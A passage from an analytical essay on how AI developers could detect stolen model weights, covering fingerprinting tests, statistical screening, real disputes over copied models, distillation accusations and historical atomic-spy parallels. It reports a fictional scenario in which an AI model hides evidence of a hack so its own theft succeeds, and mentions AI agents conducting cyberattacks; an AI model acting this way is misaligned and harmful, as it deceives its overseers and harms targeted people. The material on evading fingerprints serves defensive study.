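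*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a statistical test. The test pairs each unit of one model with the most similar unit of the other, then checks whether the paired units are in the same position in their layers. Suppose a layer has only ten units and all ten pairs match in position. There are 3,628,800 ways to order ten units, so two unrelated models would produce this result by luck about once in 3.6 million tries. The p-value is therefore about 0.0000003.

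A p-value here is the probability that two models with no common origin would look at least this much alike. It is not the probability that the rival is innocent, which also depends on how likely a theft was in the first place. A p-value of 0.03 would mean very little, because three in every hundred unrelated pairs would score that low or lower. The real test measures how well the two orders agree in each layer and combines the results, so it doesn't require a perfect match.

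Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models that share the architecture of Meta's Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related, and the test found all of them. In the cases reported in detail, the p-values were too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. One of the models was Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2. Its developers had trained it on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5 percent as many as Meta used for Llama 2. A thief who retrained a frontier model on that scale would spend much of the money saved by stealing it.

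An accused company would worry more about false alarms, especially if it had trained on much the same public text as its accuser. To check for them, the researchers trained two models with the same architecture and data but different random starting numbers. They ran four tests at each of four stages of training. Only one of the 16 p-values fell below 0.05, about what chance would produce.

These exact p-values assume that the two models have the same architecture and that nobody has deliberately disguised one of them. For other cases, Zhu and colleagues built a second test that uses activations, the numbers a model's units produce as it reads text. The test matches units between the two models using one set of activations, matches them again using another set, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, as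 p-values for unrelated models should be. For related pairs they were close to zero, even after the researchers had retrained single layers from scratch. The test could also identify the layers that Meta had reused from Llama 3.1 8B in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. But no theorem guarantees its error rate, and nobody can test it against every possible disguise in advance.

Neither test shows which model came first, or whether both were derived from a third model. An owner that trained its model from scratch and never released it doesn't have this problem, because nobody else should have anything derived from its weights. It can also run the comparison privately, since it needs only its own file and the rival's published one. To persuade a court, it would probably have to let an expert examine its secret weights.

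A thief who published a lightly altered copy would therefore take a large risk, because the owner could identify the model as soon as somebody thought to compare the files. A rival that knows about these tests has a good reason to keep the weights private.

### If the rival sells only access

Customers of a closed model see the text it produces and sometimes the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. The obvious test, asking the owner's model and the suspected copy the same questions and comparing their answers, can miss a stolen model or flag one that wasn't stolen.

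Comparing models' predictions can fail to show that one model was built from another. Zhu and colleagues found that Code Llama, a programming model that Meta built from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its predictions than two independently trained models did. The comparison can also wrongly link unrelated models. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied an earlier similarity test to two small models from the Pythia family, which researchers had trained separately on almost the same data. The two scored 0.80 for similarity, while one of them scored only 0.77 with a model fine-tuned from it. The test gave the separately trained pair a p-value of about 0.00001, which looks like overwhelming evidence of common origin.

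Shared knowledge explains some of these mistakes. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) points out that unrelated models can give identical answers to natural questions because they have learned the same public facts. Randomness also causes problems, since a model may word its answer differently each time. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (2026) found that text-based tests became less reliable at higher temperature settings. Its method instead checks whether the suspect model is closer to the owner's model than to a set of public reference models.

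**Planted responses.** An owner can also prepare for a theft by training its model to respond in a way that no unrelated model would. In the simplest version, the model is trained to answer a secret, meaningless prompt with a secret phrase. If a rival's model answers that prompt with the same phrase, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Newer methods hide the mark in the meaning of ordinary answers. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) sets out three requirements for such a mark: the owner can add it, it survives common changes to the model, and the owner can recover it from answers alone. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), researchers trained models to organise their conclusions on certain subjects using private templates. They then recognised the marked model in all 57 combinations of model and condition that they tried, and saw no false positives among the unmarked models.

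Those are good results, but a perfect record in a limited experiment doesn't rule out errors. If a test wrongly flagged none of 100 unrelated models, its true false-positive rate could still be about 3 percent. The owner also has to plant the mark before the theft, and an insider with access to the weights may know about it.

**The order of the training data.** Kuditipudi and colleagues use a trace that the owner doesn't have to plant. Language models memorise examples from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so the order is random and only models from that training run should reflect it. The owner gives the suspect model a large sample of passages from the training data and records the probability it assigns to each one. If later passages tend to score higher, the suspect model probably derives from the owner's.

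The effect is tiny, with a correlation usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of passages. A rough measure of the strength of the evidence is

signal ≈ correlation × √(number of passages)

where unrelated models would exceed a signal of 1 about one time in six, and a signal of 6 about once in a billion. With a correlation of 0.01, ten thousand passages give a signal of 1, which is worthless, and a million give a signal of 10, which is overwhelming.

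Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 models derived from Pythia and 12 from OLMo, another family of open research models. The models had between 1 and 12 billion parameters. Using 100,000 tokens, the test gave p-values of at most 0.00000001 for 25 of the 29 Pythia models. Using 5 million tokens, it gave p-values below 0.0001 for all 12 OLMo models. Three of the four exceptions gave little or no signal, but those three had also become much worse at predicting text than the models they came from. A thief who evaded the test this way would therefore have made the stolen model worse.

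The trace can survive a great deal of further training. The researchers tested one OLMo model using the order of its data from an earlier period of training. The model had since trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens. The test still gave a p-value below 0.0001, but it needed 256 million tokens of queries.

The test also revealed an error in the documentation of one Pythia model, which describes the training data as a version without duplicates. The model's memory instead matched the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰. Many researchers had used this model to study how training works, apparently without noticing the error.

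Cost is unlikely to stop an AI company from running the test. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that a test with 64 million tokens would cost $179 at the May 2025 prices of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. A bigger obstacle is that many services return only text, without probabilities. The owner can estimate them by asking the model to continue each passage and counting how often it gives the right next token. When the researchers did this with three million passages and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one try per passage gave a p-value of 0.00016 and four tries gave 0.0000006. But a rival might notice millions of odd queries and block them. Nobody has published such a test on a stolen frontier model.

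An owner who can't query the rival's model can look for the same trace in text that the rival has published. One version of this test needed more than a million tokens before the typical p-value fell below 0.05, even for an unaltered model. Another version needs only a few hundred tokens, but the owner has to repeat the last part of its training several times with the data in a different order. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the typical p-value was about 0.001, but it was above 0.06 in a quarter of the trials, so a result from this test might justify a closer look but not an accusation.

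**Signatures in the probabilities.** Some models can be identified from a single generation step, if the service shows enough of their probabilities. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a signature produced by the last two operations in a typical language model. The first scales the model's internal numbers so that they lie on a sphere. The second stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipse with thousands of dimensions, whose shape depends on the model's weights.

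In two dimensions the sphere is just a circle. Suppose model A stretches it to three times its width and leaves its height alone. All of model A's outputs (x, y) then satisfy

x²/9 + y² = 1

The output (2.4, 0.6) fits, because 5.76/9 + 0.36 = 1. Model B stretches the circle to four times its width and twice its height, so its outputs satisfy x²/16 + y²/4 = 1. For the same output, the left side of that equation is 0.45 instead of 1, so the output can't have come from model B. Two ellipses in a plane can cross, but with thousands of dimensions an output is extremely unlikely to lie on both by accident.

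The researchers tried this on four open models, and the model that had produced an output always fitted it best, by several orders of magnitude. The signature is also hard to fake without the weights. They estimate that collecting enough outputs to reconstruct the ellipse of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost more than $150,000, and that calculating the ellipse of a 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years with current methods.

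The signature doesn't survive changes to the weights. It could distinguish the final version of one model from a version saved shortly before the end of training, so a stolen model would stop matching after a little more training. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) describes another natural signature with the same weakness, based on the order in which a model ranks possible tokens. Finlayson and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that gave access to the necessary probabilities, and only for a few models. These signatures would mostly catch a rival that ran the stolen file unchanged and let customers see the model's probabilities.

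### Screening hundreds of models

An owner that doesn't know whom to suspect might test every competing model it can reach. Suppose there are 500 such models, exactly one is stolen, and the test recognises a stolen model 95 percent of the time.

| Chance of accusing an unrelated model | Expected false accusations | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 66% |
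| 0.002% | 0.01 | 99% |

A test that wrongly accuses one unrelated model in a hundred sounds accurate, but five out of six accusations would be wrong. If none of the models were stolen, the owner would still expect to accuse five of them. (The table keeps the detection rate at 95 percent throughout. In practice a stricter test would miss more stolen models.)

The usual remedy is to divide the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false accusation below 1 percent across 500 models, the owner should act only on p-values below 0.01 ÷ 500, or 0.00002. The best p-values from the weight and training-order tests are far below this threshold. The p-value from text alone is too high with one try per passage but low enough with four.

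A stricter threshold doesn't help if the p-value itself is wrong. The false match between the two Pythia models had a p-value of about 0.00001, so it would have passed even the corrected threshold. The similarity test compared the pair with reference models from other developers, which were trained on different data. That comparison showed that the two Pythia models were unusually alike, but not that their shared training data was the reason. The owner should therefore try any test on models that closely resemble its own but were not copied from it before using the test to accuse anyone.

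### Miqu, Llama3-V and Pangu

Three public disputes give some idea of how an owner or an outsider recognises a copied model, though none was a covert insider theft.

In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared on the message board 4chan and performed close to the best models of the time on some tests, according to The Decoder. Users soon guessed that it came from Mistral, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this on 31 January. TechBriefly (2024) quotes him as blaming "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. He described the leaked file as a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had trained from Llama 2.

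Zhu and colleagues later compared Miqu with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The p-value was too small for the computer to represent, compared with 0.57 for an unrelated Llama 3.1 model of the same size. The test therefore worked on a real leaked file, even after compression. But it confirmed only that Miqu descended from Llama 2, as many models do. Showing that Miqu was Mistral's would have required Mistral's own weights or the key to its watermark. It isn't clear whether Mistral used either, because by then users had already guessed correctly.

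In the second case, the evidence was that two models made the same mistakes. On 29 May 2024 a small team that included two Stanford students announced Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. Chinese internet users noticed that it resembled MiniCPM, a model from the Chinese company ModelBest and researchers at Tsinghua University. According to China Daily, ModelBest confirmed on 2 June that Llama3-V could read the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, a collection of ancient Chinese texts. Liu Zhiyuan of Tsinghua told Xinhua that his team had scanned and annotated the slips itself and never published the data. Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model* reports that Llama3-V even made the same errors as MiniCPM. The two students apologised on 3 June, and Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) reports that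 they admitted failing to credit the Chinese researchers.

The unpublished data had accidentally served the same purpose as a planted response. The shared ability was good evidence, because an independent team could not have trained on those scans, and the shared errors strengthened it. Neither proved by itself that the team had copied the weights, since a model can also learn another model's mistakes by training on its answers, but the apology settled the question.

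The Pangu dispute did not end that way. On 30 June 2025 the Chinese company Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later an anonymous author called HonestAGI claimed that the model derived from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. In TMTPost, zhangxinyue (2025) reported that HonestAGI had found a correlation of 0.927 between the distributions of certain parameters in the two models, and a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code.

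Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab as saying it had not built the model by further training another company's model. The lab also said it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab acknowledged drawing on other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy still available.

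The copyright notice is weak evidence about the weights, because a company can reuse published code to run a model that it trained itself, and open-source licences usually require it to keep the notice. The 0.927 figure is a correlation, not a p-value, and it means little unless we know how strongly unrelated models correlate. The heights of two unrelated children, measured on every birthday, would correlate even more strongly, because all children grow. The parameters of many models may likewise change in a similar way from layer to layer.

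Anyone could download both models, so researchers could have applied a test designed to compare models with different architectures, such as the second one from Zhu and colleagues. No independent test seems to have settled the question. Neither the anonymous claim nor the company's denial deserves much confidence, because the claim's error rate is uncertain and the company has an obvious interest in denying it.

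In all three cases, outsiders raised the question within days of the model's release. They could do so because the weights were public or the copied model had a visible peculiarity. A rival that sold access to a well-disguised frontier model would give them less evidence.

### Copied or distilled?

A rival's model may also resemble the owner's because of distillation, in which the rival sends the owner's model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The rival's model can acquire some of the original's abilities, style and even mistakes without the rival obtaining any of the original's weights.

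On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling such campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew.

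The public replies came mainly from the Chinese government, not from the six companies. The Foreign Ministry called the claims unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The Commerce Ministry called them groundless, but it also defended distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). These positions are compatible, but the defence of distillation would matter less if the claims were simply groundless.

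The same argument had already taken place over Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. American officials then accused the company of distilling it from American models. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, records the Chinese government's first direct denial. According to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, several researchers also objected that the accusers had shown no evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

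The fingerprinting methods differ in how well they distinguish a distilled model from a copied one. Researchers have tested them mostly on fine-tuned copies, so several entries below for distilled models are informed guesses.

| Test | Copied, then fine-tuned | Distilled into a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights or activations | related | unrelated |
| Comparing ordinary answers | often similar | often similar |
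| Secret prompt and response | usually present | probably absent |
| Planted habit in ordinary answers | usually present | possibly present |
| Order of the training data | usually present | probably weak or absent |
| Signature in the probabilities | lost | absent |

Comparing the weights gives the clearest answer. Zhu and colleagues define two models as independent if they started from different random numbers, even if one later learned from the other's outputs. Moonshot published K3's weights, so an American company could compare them with its own. A match would point to copying or a shared ancestor. A negative result would be strong evidence against copying, but it would not show whether K3 was distilled, meaning trained on the other model's outputs.

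With a closed model, the best evidence of theft is probably a secret prompt and response. Someone distilling the model learns only from the answers to their own questions, and would be very unlikely to ask the secret one. A planted habit that appears in ordinary answers is easier for the owner to check, but a rival's model could learn it from those answers. The training-order test is harder to interpret because a low p-value shows that the suspect model isn't independent of the owner's training run, and a distilled model isn't fully independent either. A distilled model wasn't trained on the owner's examples in their original order, so any trace would probably be faint, but Kuditipudi and colleagues' experiments concentrated on fine-tuned descendants.

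An owner could therefore mistake distillation for theft, but the opposite mistake may be more likely. Distillation is common, and three American agencies have said that several leading Chinese companies do it. A company that already believes a rival is training on its outputs can attribute almost any resemblance to that, and may see no reason to check whether someone also stole the weights.

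## What if the rival keeps the stolen model secret?

A state or company could run a stolen model only inside its own data centres, for research, software or intelligence work. Outsiders would never see its answers, so they could not use fingerprinting to identify it. Sella Nevo, who directs a security research centre at RAND, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that the owner's usual monitoring of customers' requests no longer helps once somebody else runs the weights. The new holder can also train away the model's safeguards.

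The Soviet government also kept quiet about its first atomic bomb, but it had to set the bomb off to find out whether it worked, and five days later an American plane collected radioactive dust from the test. A rival can test a stolen model indoors, without releasing anything that another country could collect and analyse. The computers draw power and give off heat, but they would do that with any model.

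Nobody has publicly caught a rival secretly running a stolen frontier model, so any estimate of how long the use would stay hidden is an inference from other kinds of spying and hacking, and from what the thief would want.

### Hide it or sell it?

The best reason to hide a stolen model is probably to protect the insider who copied it. The model will soon be outdated, but an insider still in place can copy the next one. Using the first model openly might set off an investigation that ends in the insider's arrest.

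The rival may also keep the theft secret because it fears retaliation. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025, the US president responds to China's theft of model weights with cyberattacks on the company that received them. A real government might also impose sanctions or tighten its export controls. A state that wanted the model for hacking would have another reason to hide it, since its targets would strengthen their defences if they knew.

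A rival that keeps the stolen model secret gives up prestige, revenue from selling access, and customers' conversations, which can supply training data. A start-up also has to impress investors, and Ding gave himself away by trying to do so. An intelligence agency needs none of this, so a theft for one would probably stay hidden longer than a theft for a start-up, although there are no known cases to check this against.

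A rival could also keep the stolen model secret, train a new model on its answers, and sell the new one. The owner's logs would contain no record of this, because the rival would run the stolen model on its own machines. The new model would look like the result of ordinary distillation, which American agencies already accuse several Chinese companies of doing.

This disguise is weaker if the owner never released the stolen model, because nobody can distil a model they can't query. If a rival's product had quirks that the owner had seen only in an unreleased model, the owner would have good reason to suspect theft, once it had ruled out that the rival's product got them from a related model that was on sale.

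### Perseus

Soviet intelligence boasted about a theft while hiding the thief. In 1991 Vladimir Chikov, a KGB officer, described an atomic spy called Perseus, supposedly a senior physicist who had worked in Chicago before moving to Los Alamos, and who was still alive. Klehr and Haynes concluded that Perseus never existed and was disinformation meant to protect Theodore Hall, who was also still alive and whom the public did not yet know as a spy.

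Details of the Perseus story support the view that it was meant to protect Hall. Accounts by KGB officers gave Perseus the covername Mlad, which was really Hall's, but a life story that didn't fit him. Hall had been a teenage junior scientist and had never worked in Chicago, so anyone searching for Perseus would have ruled him out. The story still misled people after the Venona cables exposed Hall in 1995. In 1999, the president of the Federation of American Scientists published his suspicion that an innocent physicist was Perseus, and then had to withdraw it.

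If Klehr and Haynes are right, the service was still protecting Hall more than 46 years after his first theft, although he had left the bomb programme in 1946. However, American codebreakers had known his name since about 1950, so the story could hide him from the public but not from the FBI. The KGB's veterans were also competing with Soviet physicists for credit at the time, and a senior physicist made a more impressive spy than a 19-year-old. That could explain the exaggeration, but it doesn't explain as well why they gave Hall's covername to a man so unlike him.

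Hall had no more secrets to give. An insider who could still copy an AI company's future models would be worth much more to the intelligence service receiving them, so it would probably give up some money or prestige to protect that person.

### What could still give it away

The obvious sign of theft is an unexplained jump in the rival's ability. If the rival keeps the model secret, outsiders would see that jump only in what the rival made with it, such as research papers, software or a stronger model of its own.

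Even when everyone can see the model, a sudden improvement can take a long time to explain. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, with a reported training cost of about $6 million. According to Just Security, Americans then argued intensely about whether China had found a better approach to AI. Three American developers described large-scale extraction from their models only thirteen months after the release. Seven months after that, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) gave the American government's account, which connects R1 to distillation.

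The agencies date DeepSeek's distillation for R1 and another model, V3, to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models DeepSeek used includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until September 2025. DeepSeek kept updating V3 after its first release, which may explain part of the mismatch. If the cause of a public model's abilities is this hard to establish, a hidden model could probably help a rival for a year or more before anyone seriously suspected theft, because distillation, better methods and more computing power would all seem likelier explanations for the rival's progress.

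**Demand for computing** would reveal even less. In 2024 Nevo estimated that running a large model cost under half a cent per 1,000 tokens, or less than $5,000 per billion. *AI 2027* describes a Chinese AI campus with the equivalent of two million Nvidia H100 processors drawing 2 gigawatts, or about a kilowatt each. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs at least eight newer processors. If each of those also drew a kilowatt, a thousand copies of the model would need 8 megawatts, or 0.4 percent of the campus's power. Even if the newer processors drew twice as much, an analyst outside the campus would be unlikely to notice.

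Large-scale research with the model would take far more computing power, but the rival could move processors from other projects. If it bought more processors, outsiders might notice the purchases within months, but they would look like those of any other growing AI company.

**Cyber operations** leave better evidence, because the attacker must enter someone else's computers. In early July 2026, up to eight AI agents spent four days attacking Taiwanese government systems and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Taiwan noticed the attack that month and began issuing warnings on 20 July, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). The Israeli security company Dream recovered the agents' "complete operational workspace" and published its findings on 12 August. But Dream could not tell which model the agents had used, as the policy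 analyst Kang Lee points out in *Dark models* (2026).

Investigators found the operation within weeks and reconstructed it in detail, but could not have told whether the model was stolen or free to download. A rise in attacks wouldn't settle the question either. Kang Lee relays a finding by the Taiwanese company TeamT5 that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they started using DeepSeek and other open models.

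If recovered files contained enough of the model's own writing, an owner might still be able to use fingerprinting to test the text for traces of its model. But the attacker would have to make a mistake, and whoever held the files would have to cooperate. Dream, for example, declined to share its data with Reuters. In another campaign in 2026, researchers got an unusually complete view because the AI agent had mistakenly started a file server in its own home directory, according to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*.

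Careful attackers can stay hidden for much longer. Nevo cites the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to Russian intelligence. The attackers hid a backdoor in routine software updates that went to 18,000 organisations, then chose more than 200 of them to spy on. They went undetected for about 14 months.

**A defector or informant** could expose the theft itself, not just its effects. Nevo's calculation about insiders at AI companies also applies to the thief's staff. If 50 employees can copy the weights, and each is 98 percent certain not to, the chance that none of them does is only a little over a third. Likewise, if 50 people at the rival know where its model came from, and each has a 98 percent chance of keeping quiet, somebody will probably talk. The rival could limit the secret to five people by telling everyone else that it had trained the model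 itself, which would reduce the chance that somebody talks to about 10 percent.

If somebody talks, the information still has to reach the owner or its government, which took from seven months to about a decade in the atomic cases. Extreme secrecy can also backfire, as it did in the Seborer case. By 1955 Needleman, the party lawyer, had heard nothing from the Seborers for three years and didn't know whether they were alive. According to Klehr and Haynes, he kept asking Jack Childs, the FBI's informant, to find out through Canadian communists, and had to explain why the family mattered. If Moscow had sent word that the Seborers were safe, Needleman might never have mentioned New Mexico.

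An informant can also be mistaken, want money or be working for the other side, as the CIA concluded about the man who delivered the W-88 document.

**Intercepted communications** exposed Fuchs and Hall because Soviet officers had to report across an ocean and their one-time pads contained reused pages. An insider today would still have to contact somebody, but modern encryption, properly used, reveals little more than the sender, recipient, time and size of each message. Once the file had arrived, the rival's engineers could work on it in one building without sending anything abroad. An intelligence agency that was already inside the rival's network might learn of the theft within days. Otherwise it might have to store encrypted messages for decades in the hope of reading them, and might never discover the theft.

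Even then, the words might be ambiguous. An engineer who wrote that the company "had" an American model could mean a stolen file, a collection of its answers, or an account bought through a reseller.

### Several weak signs

Investigators might hope that several weak signs would add up to a strong case. They can combine evidence by starting with the odds that a theft has happened and updating them for each sign:

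new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign after a theft ÷ chance of the sign without one)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that they start out thinking there is a 5 percent chance that a particular rival stole the model, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that each weak sign is twice as likely to appear if the theft happened than if it didn't, and that a good witness or document is a hundred times as likely.

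| Evidence | Odds of theft | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One weak sign | 2 to 19 | 10% |
| Four independent weak signs | 16 to 19 | 46% |
| One good witness or document | 100 to 19 | 84% |

Four weak signs would justify an investigation only if they were independent. A rival that had bought more processors and distilled heavily could show a jump in ability, higher demand for computing and better hacking all at once, without having stolen anything. Together, those three signs would then be little stronger as evidence than one. A person or document from inside the rival would therefore probably matter more than any amount of watching from outside, as it did for most of the atomic spies.

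### Quick discovery in published scenarios

In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies and hackers steal Agent-2, the best model of a fictional American company called OpenBrain, in February 2027. An AI system that monitors network traffic detects the unusual transfer before DeepCent, the Chinese company that receives the model, has made much use of it. OpenBrain tells the White House, and the signs of a state operation are "unmistakable". Because the transfer reveals the theft, the scenario offers no reason to think that secret use would reveal one.

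The kind of theft in the scenario also leads to quick discovery. China's leaders expect OpenBrain to notice and think they may get only one chance, so they have little reason to be subtle. An employee who is authorised to move the file, or who carries it out on a drive, might not cause an unusual transfer. An intelligence service that hoped to use that employee again would have good reason to prefer this quieter method.

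In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, Dean (2025) expects the US government to find out "within a month" of the theft. That is plausible if a monitor catches a multi-terabyte transfer, but much less so if the monitor misses it, because other signs would usually take longer to appear. Even discovery within a month would be late, because DeepCent needs only about a month in the scenario to run its computers almost as efficiently as the Americans.

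Dean uses the atomic spies to estimate how many employees leak secrets, not how long a theft stays hidden. He assumes that about 0.5 percent of the leading American company's roughly 1,000 employees are leaking secrets to China, which he considers roughly consistent with the rate among the most important thousand people on the Manhattan Project. The same history would suggest that identifying the spies takes years. That doesn't contradict Dean's estimate of a month, because his estimate is for learning of a theft rather than identifying the thief, and because the computers of the 1940s kept no access logs. But anyone who bases the number of spies on the Manhattan Project should explain why discovery would be so much faster.

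*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, includes one theft that is noticed and one that is not. The theft of Agent-2 is "not subtle", and DeepCent prepares to release the model as Deep-1. In October 2027, Chinese hackers also steal its much stronger successor, Agent-4, and nobody at OpenBrain notices. Agent-4, which does much of the company's security work, hides evidence of the hack so that the theft will succeed.

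By early November, American intelligence has noticed that DeepCent has a far more capable model than it had two months before, but the government still doesn't learn of the theft. The president responds by moving most of OpenBrain's computing power to an American competitor in order to catch up with China. The theft is fictional, but real officials could plausibly make the same mistake, treating a rival's sudden progress as a reason to build faster without asking whether the model was stolen from their own country.

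## Can late attribution deter theft?

Stealing model weights for a rival requires an insider who copies the file and a state or company that wants it. The fear of being named years later might deter either of them. An insider can go to prison, while a government risks sanctions or retaliation, and its intelligence officers will probably never be tried.

### The insider's calculation

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), treated a criminal as somebody who weighs the gain from a crime against its likely cost. With an allowance for delay, that cost is

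expected penalty = chance of punishment × severity × discount for delay

The discount is there because most people care less about a bad outcome the further off it is. Suppose an engineer cares 10 percent less about a year in prison for each year it is delayed, and expects a 20 percent chance of a ten-year sentence that begins eight years after the theft. The first year of that sentence counts as 0.9⁸, or 0.43 of a year in prison starting today, the second as 0.39, and so on. All ten years together count as 2.8 years, and a 20 percent chance of serving them counts as 0.56. The table shows the result when one number changes.

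| | Chance | Sentence | Delay | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | 10 years | 8 years | 0.56 years |
| Longer sentence | 20% | 20 years | 8 years | 0.76 years |
| Higher chance | 40% | 10 years | 8 years | 1.12 years |
| Shorter delay | 20% | 10 years | 1 year | 1.17 years |

On these invented numbers, doubling the sentence from ten years to twenty adds only about a third to the expected penalty, because the extra ten years are so far away. Doubling the chance of punishment doubles the expected penalty, and punishing the thief after one year instead of eight slightly more than doubles it.

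In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, a 2013 review of research on ordinary crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the chance of being caught deters people much more than the length of the sentence. In Florida, for example, punishments rise sharply when an offender turns 18, but the economists David Lee and Justin McCrary found that offending hardly fell at that birthday. In Buenos Aires, police began guarding Jewish institutions after a terrorist bombing in July 1994. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found that car theft on the guarded blocks fell by about 75 percent compared with other blocks, but barely changed a block or two away.

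The evidence on delay is weaker. Hawaii's HOPE programme gave people on probation a few days in jail soon after each violation, and its first trial reported large improvements. A later trial at four mainland sites found little difference from ordinary probation. Car thieves in Buenos Aires are also very different from engineers at AI companies, who have bigger salaries to lose and may plan further ahead.

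Delay can also reduce the chance of punishment by giving the thief more time to leave the country. American prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges, including for theft of trade secrets. That period does not run while the suspect is a fugitive, and a thief who keeps the file may be committing a further offence. But if identifying the thief took as long as it did with Seborer, prosecutors could be too late to bring charges for the copying.

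### Four spies from Los Alamos

Historians know of four people who spied for the Soviet Union inside Los Alamos. Two of them went to prison.

| Spy | First theft to attribution | Sentence | Time served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | 7 or 8 years | 14 years | a little over 9 years |
| Greenglass | 5½ years | 15 years | about 9½ years |
| Hall | about 5 years | never charged | none |
| Seborer | 10–11 years | out of reach in the Soviet bloc | none |

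The identified spies served an average of nearly five years in prison, which is a serious penalty even after a discount for delay. A spy should probably have expected less than that, because any unidentified Los Alamos spy served no time.

However, deterrence depends on what people believe, and until 1995 the public record was much more frightening than the table. Newspaper readers knew of two Los Alamos spies, Fuchs and Greenglass, and both had gone to prison. The United States had also executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1953. By keeping quiet about Hall and Seborer, the American government made punishment look more certain than it was. The KGB knew that punishment was less certain and could reassure a nervous recruit.

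### Hall's escape

Hall was 18 and in his third year at Harvard when the Manhattan Project hired him, and he reached Los Alamos in January 1944. According to The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal*, he came to fear an American monopoly on the bomb and hoped that a Soviet bomb would deter the United States from using its own. His friend and former roommate, Saville Sax, carried his information about the implosion design to Soviet agents.

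The FBI began pursuing Hall in April 1950, after the codebreakers had found his name and Sax's. By then Hall was a doctoral student in biophysics at the University of Chicago. His older brother Edward, an Air Force major, was designing rocket engines for nuclear missiles at a secret facility in Ohio. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, waited more than eight months to tell the Air Force about Theodore. In his letter of January 1951, he attributed the information to "a highly confidential source of known reliability".

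In March 1951 FBI agents in Chicago questioned Hall and Sax separately for three hours. Hall denied ever giving information to anybody not entitled to it, or being asked to. On 17 March, Hall's brother Edward arrived unannounced after driving all night from Ohio. He signalled that the telephone was probably bugged, and the brothers went for a walk. When the FBI interviewed Edward in June, he said he had last visited Hall a year earlier. He promised to try to persuade Hall to cooperate, and later reported that he had failed.

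The FBI effectively gave up on Hall in February 1952, ending its constant surveillance, telephone taps and mail interception. Hall moved to Cambridge University in 1962. The next year an MI5 officer suggested that he ease his conscience by confessing, and he declined. In 1966 FBI agents in Boston questioned Roy Glauber, a physicist who had roomed with Hall. Hall had told Glauber in 1944 that he had met a Soviet agent, but Glauber denied knowing about it. Hall worked at Cambridge until he retired in the mid-1980s. The public learned of his spying only when the National Security Agency released the cables in 1995, four years before he died.

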